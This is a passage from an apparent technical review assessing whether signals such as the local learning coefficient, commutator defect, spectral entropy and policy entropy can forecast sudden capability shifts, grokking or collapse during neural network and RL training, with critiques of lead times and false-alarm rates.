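The uncertainty in the LLC estimates doesn't easily explain this. Phase 2b can lead only if the LLC rises less per unit of regret removed in the shift from phase 1 to phase 2b than in the shift from phase 2b to phase 3. Elliott and colleagues compared these two rates in the 23 runs to show that the LLC is not simply a linear function of regret, and found that they differed clearly (p ≈ 0.0001). The averages in the table show the steeper rise in the first shift, so they don't meet the condition for phase 2b to lead.

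The predicted times are also far too early. The shift from phase 1 to phase 2b took about 990 gradient steps, and each step used at least 9,600 episodes. That is more than 9 million episodes, over a thousand times the predicted number.

Part of the mismatch comes from the units. In supervised learning, the loss is a log-probability and has a natural scale, but the scale of rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy and the LLCs unchanged but makes every regret gap ten times larger, so n\* in the earlier example falls from 20,000 to 1,500. Some scale could give the right time for one shift, but no scale would put the shifts in the right order.

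The formula is better at predicting the direction of change. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 at γ = 0.98 increases the regret gap between phases 2b and 3 from about 2.2 to 2.9 times the gap between phases 1 and 2b. This makes phase 2b less competitive, and the runs did begin to skip it.

A much simpler method gave good times for the shift from phase 1 to phase 2b. Elliott and colleagues fitted

gradient steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

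which was never more than 9.1% off in any run. They fitted it to the same runs, so it still needs a test on new settings, and it can't tell when a run will skip phase 2b. But it shows that the timing barely depended on the seed, so this shift was probably not a random jump.

### What a forecaster could know during the plateau

This check used all three phases, which were known only after the runs had finished. During phase 1, a forecaster could have measured the current policy's LLC and, because the grid is so small, its regret. But the formula also needs both numbers for the next policy, which training had not yet found.

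If the next policy is unknown, the formula only limits how complex it can be for a given drop in regret. After a million episodes, the formula favors a policy with 0.01 less regret than the current one only if its LLC is less than about 720 higher. This rules out some very complex policies, but it doesn't identify which of the others exist or whether training can reach them.

The LLC might still work as a warning signal if it moved before the policy did. In the gridworld, it stayed steady through phase 1 and rose rapidly during the shifts, so there was no clear lead time. It also declined slowly within phase 3 of every run, when no shift was coming and the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this decline to training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A monitor that treated every movement of the LLC as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

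Elliott and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they estimated the LLC using only episodes with cheese in the corner. The estimate often spiked or changed slope at the shift from phase 2b to phase 3, although regret on those episodes was zero before and after. The LLC can therefore reveal a change that a test misses. However, the estimates were noisy, and they changed at the shift, not before it. Elliott and colleagues also suggest estimating the LLC of separate layers, which might show structure forming before the policy changes.

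### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

A Bayesian learner compares all policies at once, however far apart they are. Gradient descent moves through the weights in small steps and can get stuck at a policy that a Bayesian learner would have abandoned. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed that whenever training shifts from one solution to another, a Bayesian learner would also switch between those solutions at some dataset size. They called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

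Chen and colleagues' network had to pass six inputs through two hidden units and reconstruct them. Each input it represents corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores one. Adding the sixth fixes three more parameters, which raises the LLC by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5, and lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048. The free energy formula predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the Bayesian probabilities, the switch came between 600 and 700. The formula can thus predict the timing well for an actual Bayesian learner when both solutions are known exactly.

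Gradient descent on the same network also moved between polygons, with falling loss and rising LLC, but Chen and colleagues never saw it switch from pentagon to hexagon. This doesn't contradict their hypothesis, which is only that every switch in training has a Bayesian counterpart. A forecaster needs the converse, that a Bayesian switch will also happen in training, but Chen and colleagues say there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of switch.

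The hypothesis could also be true despite the mismatch in the gridworld. A Bayesian learner's preference between phases 1 and 2b does reverse at about 6,100 episodes, although by then it would prefer phase 3 to both. Gradient descent may reach phase 2b first because phase 2b is closer. In that case, the path through the weights determines the next strategy, and the formula doesn't include that path.

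Elliott and colleagues accept that the link is unproven. They use the Bayesian learner to make predictions they can test on real training, and count the opposing staircases as evidence that the two kinds of learning have something in common. That is reasonable, but the evidence is fairly weak, because any process that learns simple policies before complex ones, such as one that passes a series of saddle points, would probably produce the same staircases. Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety*, also treats the question of which solution training selects as open.

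### Evidence from supervised learning

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) tracked the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, without looking at what the model had learned, and then checked for changes in each stage.

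| Training steps | LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | rose | which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | rose | common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | fell | attention to the previous token, a part of induction heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | rose | complete induction heads and better use of earlier text |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. The third row comes closest to an early warning, because the LLC changed direction before the model became much better at using earlier text. But the LLC fell, whereas the usual Bayesian switch raises it, and they say no theory yet fully explains such falls. They also located the stages by smoothing the whole curve, so a forecaster watching a live run would have recognised the turn somewhat later. They have not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

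The trade-off has had more success at predicting which of two known solutions will come first. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers to continue a series of examples that follow a linear rule from a fixed set of M rules. The network can use a general method that works for any linear rule or memorise the set, which is more accurate on the training rules. When M is large, memorising requires a more complex solution and improves accuracy less, so the theory predicts a later switch from the general method to memorising.

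For M between 16 and 128, the networks did approach the general method first and then memorise the rules. At M = 362 and above, they stayed with the general method to the end of training. By the formula, they should eventually leave it at any finite M, so a forecaster relying on the formula would have expected a shift that did not happen during training. Carroll and colleagues could not tell why the networks stayed. Their possible reasons are too little training, too small a network, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference from Bayesian learning.

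Grokking is harder still to fit into the formula, because a network that memorises already has almost no training loss. With ΔG close to zero, the main terms favour the solution with the lower LLC from the start, so there is no n\* at which the preference switches. Cullen and colleagues worked out the LLC for small networks that do modular addition, and found that the estimated LLC tracked the start of generalisation during training. They don't equate the amount of data with training time, because the amount of data is fixed throughout a grokking run. They use the theory only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing of the jump to the dynamics of gradient descent.

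## How reliably do measured signals precede sudden generalisation?

If the dynamics of gradient descent set the timing of grokking, a forecaster needs to measure those dynamics during the plateau. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the curvature of the loss around the current weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over its available dimensions. Both quantities usually change before the network generalises, but neither has yet given a reliable forecast.

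### Does it matter which batch comes first?

The commutator defect measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. Starting from weights θ, the program takes a step using batch A of the training examples and then a step using batch B, and arrives at θ_AB. It then returns to θ and takes the steps in the opposite order, which leads to θ_BA. The defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

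where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at θ, η is the step size and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and D would be 0. When the loss is curved, the first step changes the gradient that the second step uses.

The defect D can rise just because the gradients have shrunk, which also happens when a network finishes memorising its training data. For example, a network might have a single weight w, with a loss of w²/2 on batch A and (w − 1)²/2 on batch B. Starting from w = 3 with a learning rate of η = 0.1, training on A and then B gives w = 2.53, while B and then A gives 2.52. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by the product of the two step lengths, 0.3 and 0.2, gives a D of about 0.17. Starting from w = 0.5, the curvature and the difference are the same, but the gradients are smaller and D is 24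 times as high, at 4. In a real network the curvature usually changes too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Each of Xu's readings is the median of five measurements. The alarm goes off at the first reading that is above 20 and more than ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings. Xu dates grokking from the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 98% accuracy on unseen data.

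The tests used two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it takes a string of 24 brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position.

| | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Training examples | 2,048 | 50 |
| Runs | 13 | 16 |
| Runs that grokked | 12 | 15 |
| Grokking runs with an alarm beforehand | 11 | 15 |
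| Lead time as a share of the steps before grokking | 44–97% | 17–98% |

The alarm preceded generalisation in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, across learning rates spanning a factor of 100 or more. This ordering is consistent, but the networks are tiny, and every run used a weight decay of 1.0, about ten times a common setting for language models. Xu needed regularisation this strong to get grokking in a reasonable time.

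The length of the warning also depends heavily on how the shift is defined. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates grokking from the first evaluation to reach 95% accuracy. For the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the two definitions give very different warning lengths.

| Run | Alarm | First reaches 95% | Stays at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
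| 3 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |

The average lead time is 800 steps by one definition and about 4,700 by the other. Most of the longer lead comes after the network has learned most of the task.

### A law that needs the grokking time first

Xu fits the lead time to a power law. If T is the step at which a network groks, the lead time on SCAN is

Δt = 0.149 · T^1.18,

and on Dyck it is 0.239 · T^1.13. The paper makes much of the exponents being above 1, because the warning then grows faster than the run itself and is longest where waiting is most expensive.

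The formula can't hold for long runs. On SCAN, the predicted lead Δt exceeds the grokking step T once T is above roughly 39,000, so the alarm would have to go off before training began. One of the runs used in the fit grokked at step 115,000, for which the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps (the true lead was 112,000). On Dyck, the limit is about 51,000 steps, and the slowest run took 68,000.

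The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any early alarm produces this pattern. The lead time is T minus the step of the alarm, which is nearly T itself when the alarm is early. For the same 11 SCAN runs, an alarm that goes off at step 1,000 whatever the network is doing has lead times that follow a power law with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² (the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.985. The figures for the defect are 1.18 and 0.990. The exponent is above 1 because a fixed delay at the start takes up a smaller share of a longer run.

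The law takes T, the time of generalisation, as its input, but a forecaster needs to estimate T from the time of the signal. Fitting the published runs this way, on logarithmic scales, gives an R² of 0.56 for SCAN and 0.46 for Dyck. The estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5. Some of this limited accuracy must come from the learning rate, which affects how soon both events happen and which developers already know.

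Among runs with the same learning rate, the time of the alarm can mislead about when a run will grok. Two SCAN runs raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. Of the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the one with the earliest alarm grokked last.

### Raising and lowering the defect

A signal that helps cause the shift would be more convincing than one that merely precedes it. Xu therefore retrained networks from the same starting weights while raising or lowering the defect, and compared the results with earlier results on modular arithmetic.

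| Change to training | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | groks | 9,500–17,500 steps | about 2,900 steps |
| One large push in the direction where order matters most | no effect | never groks | about 1,500 |
| Repeated small noise at right angles to the gradient | no effect | about 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Remove the part of each gradient outside the main directions of learning | never groks | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |
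| Penalise that part instead | never groks | never groks | delayed |

Lowering the defect delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, while raising it helped on one, had mixed effects on another and had no effect on the third. The speed-up on SCAN is doubtful because three ordinary runs at the same learning rate, reported elsewhere in the paper, grokked after 6,500 to 7,200 steps, sooner than the supposedly accelerated run.

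The evidence from modular arithmetic also needs care. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, the earlier paper by the same author, reports that no network grokked when each gradient was restricted to the 16 main directions in which the weights had been moving. But restricting it to 16 random directions also stopped grokking. In a milder and more informative test, removing three quarters of the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking by 20–25%, whereas doing the same with random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps.

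Even a necessary cause can be a poor warning, because it may also be present when generalisation doesn't follow. In the earlier paper, the defect rose to 30–50 times its baseline on two arithmetic rules that the networks never learned to generalise, far past the tenfold threshold. It rose at least 500-fold on the rules the networks did grok, but the curves for the two groups overlapped early in training, so they could be told apart only in retrospect. A higher threshold might separate them, but it would reduce the lead time, and researchers would have to choose it on one set of runs and test it on another. Another difficulty is that the defect grew comparably in networks trained on the learnable rules without weight decay, which didn't generalise.

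Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay on SCAN and Dyck, but the zero is the number of controls that grokked. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires the number of controls in which the warning signal appeared.

### Entropy that falls before the answer appears

Truong and colleagues look at the layer just before the output of a small transformer, where each input becomes a list of d = 128 numbers. They feed in 512 training examples and work out how the resulting lists vary. Let p₁ be the share of the total variance along the direction of greatest variation, p₂ the share along the next, and so on. The normalised spectral entropy is

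H = −(1/ln d) Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy H is 1 if the variance is spread equally over all 128 directions and 0 if it all lies along one. If m directions share it equally, H is ln m/ln 128. An entropy of 0.78, roughly the value at the start of training, corresponds to about 44 equally used directions, and 0.61 corresponds to about 19.

In their main experiment, Truong and colleagues trained ten networks on addition modulo 97, using a fifth of the addition table as training data and a weight decay of 1.0. The networks memorised the data within about 500 steps and reached 99% accuracy on unseen pairs after 14,360 steps on average. Entropy fell throughout the period in between. The researchers give 0.609 as the critical entropy threshold and report that entropy collapsed before generalisation in all ten runs, with an average lead of 1,020 steps.

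The threshold of 0.609 and the lead of 1,020 steps come from different rules. The threshold is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. An alarm set at 0.609 would be too late for a run that generalises at 0.654, because its entropy would not yet have fallen to the threshold. In a separate set of five runs, three generalised while their entropy was still above the threshold. The lead is measured from the first time entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within five readings (1,000 steps), and is about 7% of the wait before generalisation.

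The forecast at least runs in the right direction, from the signal to the remaining time:

ΔT = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.709, the formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before the shift. It explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time, compared with 7% for a similar fit based on the size of the weights. But Truong and colleagues put the 95% range at about 6,000 steps either way, so the shift could come immediately or more than 11,000 steps later.

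The paper also gives an average error of 4.1%, but this is for forecasts made *one step before grokking*. The error is measured as a percentage of the step at which the run groks. On a run of 14,360 steps, 4.1% is about 590 steps, while a forecast that grokking would happen immediately would be off by one step. The claimed warning of 12,370 steps starts when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking step, and nobody can identify that moment until the run has grokked.

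An intervention gives some support to the idea that falling entropy matters. Mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's own kept entropy higher and delayed grokking to an average of 19,420 steps. When the experimenters also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was longer, but 28 of 30 networks still grokked. They acknowledge that mixing may disturb training in other ways.

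Entropy can also collapse without any generalisation. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on addition modulo 41. It memorised its data within 500 steps, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, so the drop in entropy would have been a false alarm.

The threshold doesn't transfer between tasks either. For combining permutations of five objects, average entropy at grokking was 0.655, and the rule for detecting a rapid fall gave a warning in only 5 of 10 runs. The paper attributes this to the task's short wait of about 4,400 steps, which left little room for a 1,000-step detection window. For a new task, it recommends training three to five networks to completion and averaging their entropy at grokking. This is sensible for laboratory experiments that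 are cheap to repeat, but it doesn't help when a run is too expensive to do twice.

### Signals that change direction

The claims about gradient dimension show how easily a signal found on one task can reverse on another. The measurement is based on a model of earthquakes. The gradient has one component for each of the network's N weights, and these components are linked at random to form a second network. Each component in the largest tenth passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the cutoff for that tenth and make them pass on value in turn. The size of the largest cascade grows like N^D across networks of different sizes, where D is the gradient dimension. Gradients made of independent random numbers give D ≈ 1.

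*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the dimension D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks learned XOR, a logical rule with only four possible inputs. The task has no unseen examples, so this sudden success is not grokking in the usual sense. It also reports that a companion study found an "identical" signature in modular addition, but *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) reports that D fell from 1.12 to 0.92 in that task.

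The second paper takes the opposite directions as evidence that the networks approach a common critical value of 1 from either side. That is possible, but two tasks are little evidence for such a general principle, and a monitor set to detect a rise would have missed the fall.

A more basic obstacle to using D as a warning is that a single run has no D, because D describes how cascades grow from one network size to the next. The crossing of 1 also appears only after the runs are aligned by their grokking times. Wang finds no clear crossing in ordinary training time.

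The paper nevertheless claims that the dimension gives 100–200 epochs of warning, because at epoch 100 it was about 1.02 in networks later classed as grokked and 1.75 in those that never grokked. But grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs, so some networks in the first group may already have generalised by epoch 100. The first group also included only six chosen network widths, while the second included every width that had failed, so the difference could partly reflect network size.

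Other geometric signals failed when Xu, who discovered them, tested them on new tasks. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, the movement of the weights concentrated in one direction and then spread out again before grokking, but on SCAN it kept concentrating during and after grokking. One pattern in the attention weights came to dominate the others before the network generalised in modular arithmetic, but only afterwards on Dyck and SCAN.

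### How to score an alarm

Most of these problems come from judging a signal only by runs where the shift occurred. Suppose a laboratory starts 100 runs, of which 10 will shift. The signal appears in 9 of those 10, and also in 18 of the other 90.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that shift | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Runs that never shift | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

A paper that studied only the first row would report that the signal preceded 90% of shifts. A developer who hears the alarm is in the first column, where 9 of 27 runs shift, or one in three. If h is the share of shifting runs with an alarm, f the share of other runs with one, and b the share of all runs that shift, the chance that an alarm is right is

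hb/(hb + f(1 − b)).

If 1 run in 10 is due to shift, the alarm is of some use, because it raises the chance of a shift from 10% to 33%, while no alarm lowers it to 1.4%. If only 1 run in 100 is due to shift, the chance after the same alarm is about 4%.

Even if most runs that shift show the signal, it doesn't follow that most runs that show the signal will shift. Assuming so is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that a person who matches the evidence is probably guilty because only a small fraction of innocent people would match. In a large city, that fraction may still include several people, while only one person is guilty.

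Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that studying only systems that collapsed can make the warning signs of tipping points look more reliable than they are. They simulated systems that had no approaching tipping point and kept the cases that happened to collapse by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down, appeared in these cases more often than they should have. A record chosen because it ends in a collapse is likely to contain an unusual run of fluctuations just before the end, which can look like a warning. Researchers who study old lake sediments can rarely avoid this selection, but those who train networks can repeat an experiment and keep the runs in which nothing happened.

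Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out how to do this for training runs:

- Define the shift by an absolute level of performance, such as 98% accuracy. A definition based on the run's own maximum can't be applied until the run is over.
- Choose the signal and its threshold on one set of runs, write them down, and score them once on new runs.
- Include runs in which the ability never appears, and set a limit on false alarms, here 5%.
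- Report hits, false alarms and lead time together. A very sensitive alarm gives long lead times and is usually wrong.

Some runs that don't shift are poor controls because they would have shifted with more training, so an alarm in one of them might have been right. Howe therefore creates controls in which the ability can't develop, for example by removing from the data anything that would reward it.

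A handful of control runs can't establish a low false-alarm rate. If 10 control runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 control runs with no false alarms. The rate also has to be measured per run rather than per reading, because a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading will raise at least one in 63% of runs with 100 independent readings.

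### Two signals that faced these tests

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, are among the few to report both hits and false alarms. They track the probabilities that a small transformer gives to the correct answers of 100 fixed training examples. Over a short window, they fit a simple linear rule for how the spread of these probabilities changes, and use the rule's error as the signal. The alarm goes off when the error stays above ten times its baseline for two windows in a row. They set this alarm criterion before testing it on 17 new modular-addition runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not.

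| Alarm rule | Hits, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline once | 5 | 11 | 31% |
| Error above 10 times baseline twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Error above 20 times baseline once | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The chosen rule had a median lead time of 1,068 steps, with a 95% range of 142 to 2,426. The signal looks excellent as a ranking of whole runs, with an AUC of 0.93, but an AUC summarises every possible threshold, and someone monitoring a run has to pick one. On another set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms, with no hits and no false alarms. Wang and colleagues accept that this leaves their threshold unvalidated and present the signal as a way to find stretches of training worth inspecting.

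The best result so far concerns induction heads in small language models. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language full of repeated passages, and tracked when each learned to predict a passage better the second time it appeared. The signal was the strength of the head that attends to the previous token, which induction heads depend on. This signal crossed its threshold about 975 steps before the ability appeared, or 15% of the run, and runs in which it crossed early were nearly always the ones that gained the ability early. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order in which runs gained the ability equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

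Forecast intervals 300 steps wide, set using half of the runs, contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 of the others. This is better than guessing, but even a constant guess of step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps, because the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in every run.

Howe then applied the rule unchanged to new settings. It succeeded in all 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language, with no false alarms in three control runs for each. Few other signals for sudden learning have passed a similar test.

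The alarm based on the previous-token signal alone failed a harder set of controls. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and removed the repeated passages so that induction heads would not help. The alarm went off in all 10 of these runs. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time as the previous-token signal removed all ten false alarms, and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in runs that did develop the ability.

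The fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold in general. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the shift, about 84%, so the expected step of the shift is 1.19 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, all five shifts fell within the rule's predicted band of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,500, that band runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the whole range of shift times under the original settings.

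The forecast works because earlier researchers had already worked out the mechanism and knew which component comes first. Howe had less success without such knowledge. One signal, based only on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, had preceded grokking by 34,200 steps, but it produced false alarms on new controls and turned out to detect mainly which runs the experimenter had altered. Another forecaster combined several measurements and gave 10,400 steps of warning on handwritten digits with few false alarms. It lost that warning when the training recipe changed, because the change disturbed the measurements that had suppressed false alarms.

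### Monitoring a network like a reactor

Some researchers propose treating such signals the way nuclear engineers treat signs of ageing in a reactor. Neutrons slowly make the steel pressure vessel brittle, and operators can't easily replace it. Engineers predict the vessel's lifetime from models of the radiation, then keep measuring the steel to check the prediction. As the vessel nears its limits, they can lower the power, heat the metal to undo part of the damage, or close the plant. The safety margins are wide and the responses are agreed beforehand, so engineers don't need any single measurement to predict when the vessel would fracture.

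A training run could be monitored throughout with a measurement that takes little compute, with planned responses to anything unexpected. One candidate is to record the loss on each of a fixed set of examples and check whether many of these losses have begun to rise and fall together, which might mean that the network is learning something the examples have in common. Hennick and Corlouer derived warning signals of this kind and tried them on four sorts of transition, but Howe points out that they don't report lead times or false-alarm rates. Another weakness is that if none of the chosen examples involves the new ability, their losses may not change when it develops.

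The comparison with reactors assumes knowledge that nobody has about networks. Engineers know what embrittlement is, can test samples of the same steel until they break, and know roughly how brittle is too brittle. Someone watching the commutator defect knows only that it has risen, and it also rises in networks that never generalise.

An unreliable alarm can still be useful if responding to it takes little time or compute. When one alarm in three is correct, responding is worthwhile if the harm prevented in a genuine case is more than three times the burden of a single response. Saving a copy of the network and running extra tests would often meet that condition, but to justify stopping a large training run, the alarm would have to be much more reliable or the danger much greater.

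## Do warning signals work for reinforcement learning and self-play?

Most of the networks in these tests learned from a fixed set of examples or a steady supply of similar ones. An agent's choices affect what it learns from next, which makes warning signals harder to interpret. If a search agent starts opening longer documents, its average uncertainty about the next word may change even though it would still act the same way in any given situation. In self-play, the opponent changes too, so a policy can go from winning to losing without its weights changing. Return can also stay flat while both sides improve, as in hide-and-seek.

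Measuring the agent on a fixed set of situations solves part of the problem. In their puzzles about keys and hammers, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested each model on the same situations before and after training, so any difference had to come from the model. A changing opponent is harder to control for, because an agent may be improving only against the opponent it currently faces.

### Language models that fail for hundreds of steps and then succeed

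*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a clear plateau and jump in a language model's performance. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles in which the model writes a small program to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model could not have learned it from the internet.

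A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. What happened in training depended on the reward.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | no progress |
| Share of tests passed | rises for about 100 steps, then stalls with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed at first, then all or nothing | under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the change, then a jump to nearly 100% |

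The model seems to have stayed on the plateau because it produced too few correct solutions. When Sun and colleagues saved correct solutions and showed them to the model again, the jump came sooner. The jump came even sooner when they also showed the model which tests it had failed, but training became less stable.

The researchers didn't try to forecast the jump, but a count of correct programs might have given some warning. The model made 768 attempts per step. Suppose that 0.01% of programs were correct at the start of the 450-step wait and that the success rate J followed the rule that 1/J falls linearly. The model would then have written about 10 correct programs in the first quarter of the wait, 14 in the second and 24 in the third. Chance could easily explain the difference between 10 and 14, but the rise to 24 is fairly clear and would have been visible about 110 steps before the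 jump. The success rate would still have been below 1% after 99% of the wait.

Partial credit was a worse guide to whether a jump would come. In a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed also rose a little and then stalled, but the model never wrote a fully correct program and no jump followed. The difficulty of the practice puzzles was no better a guide. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on one of two other families that were about equally hard. Practice at matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while practice at comparing numbers left the model stuck.

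Even a count of successes can mislead when a wrong method sometimes produces the right answer. Huang and colleagues point out that on long problems, the early successes may be mostly lucky guesses, which teach the model very little.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' forecast is the expected number of groups with a successful switch, which can be calculated before training starts. Counting groups works better than counting attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 total attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when groups had 256.

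In one test, the switch was so rare that no run had learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count of successful groups. This is weaker evidence than a blind test would give, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted their curve to all 400 runs, apparently including these. They then changed the training recipe in twelve ways. The count still predicted better than the number of problems or attempts, but some recipes needed two to three times as many successful groups. A single formula for all the recipes failed on those outside the range it was fitted to, so a developer with a new recipe would have to recalibrate it.

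Their restart experiment bears on whether a warning is possible. With the total amount of training fixed, 9 of 10 seeds succeeded with one long run, 7 with two restarts, 5 with four and 3 with eight. If the wait were memoryless, restarting would not have changed the chance of success. Ten seeds are few, and a short run also has less time to finish learning, but the drop suggests that something useful builds up during the plateau, which a good enough measurement could detect.

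### Does falling entropy show where reward will level off?

Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 if the model always chooses the same token, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it chooses two tokens equally often. In reinforcement learning, entropy usually falls as the model settles on the kinds of answer that earn reward.

Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that reward and entropy often follow a simple curve, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

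R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Since H can't fall below 0, performance can't rise above b − a. Suppose a model scores 30% when its entropy is 0.6 and 40% when it is 0.3. The curve through these two points has a = 0.21 and b = 0.69, so the score should level off at about 47%.

This predicts how high the next plateau will be. It doesn't predict timing unless the forecaster can also predict how fast entropy will fall, and a smooth curve cannot represent a jump. It also assumes that the model keeps using up its entropy in the same way. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes why learning might stop: the policy's entropy limits the size of the gradient, so a model that is nearly certain of every token hardly changes.

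Some experiments fit this account. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a model trained with GRPO, a common method that compares attempts within a group, had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same step. A model trained with a method that kept entropy stable continued to improve after that point.

But low entropy doesn't always mean a low performance ceiling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy was an unreliable guide to performance on most benchmarks, and that the relationship depended heavily on the task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its three-billion-parameter model still solved 61% of the problems and its seven-billion-parameter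 model solved 71%. Entropy may therefore help a developer extrapolate a run whose curve is already clear, but the developer can't infer much from a particular entropy value alone.

### Signals before a collapse

A run can also shift for the worse. Several researchers report signals that came before such a collapse, but they found most of these signals after the runs had already failed.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the guide that described the stalled search agent, makes the most specific claim. Verma trained the agent with four versions of a method that scored different parts of the reward separately, and none worked. In these runs, the number of search-and-read turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma recommends treating more than 1.5 times the usual number of turns as an alarm, and responding by saving a copy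 of the model and lowering the learning rate.

The idea is sensible, because reward arrives only at the end of an episode and an agent may flounder before it fails, but the evidence is thin. Verma chose the threshold afterwards from the same four runs and calls it a rule of thumb. The guide's table also describes the runs differently: the first failed, the second crashed or became unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth stopped at about step 250 having learned nothing. It is therefore unclear how many of them had a spike in turns followed by a fall in reward. The guide also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because an agent that is learning to search more thoroughly will also take more turns.

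*RAGEN* (2025) proposes a different signal, the spread of rewards across attempts. It trained language-model agents on small games, including FrozenLake, where the player must cross an icy grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place.

| Game | Spread of rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | fell sharply at step 40 | collapsed at step 90 |
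| Choosing between slot machines | reached its lowest point at about step 70 | peaked at step 120 |
| Sokoban | collapsed near step 10 | collapsed near step 10 |

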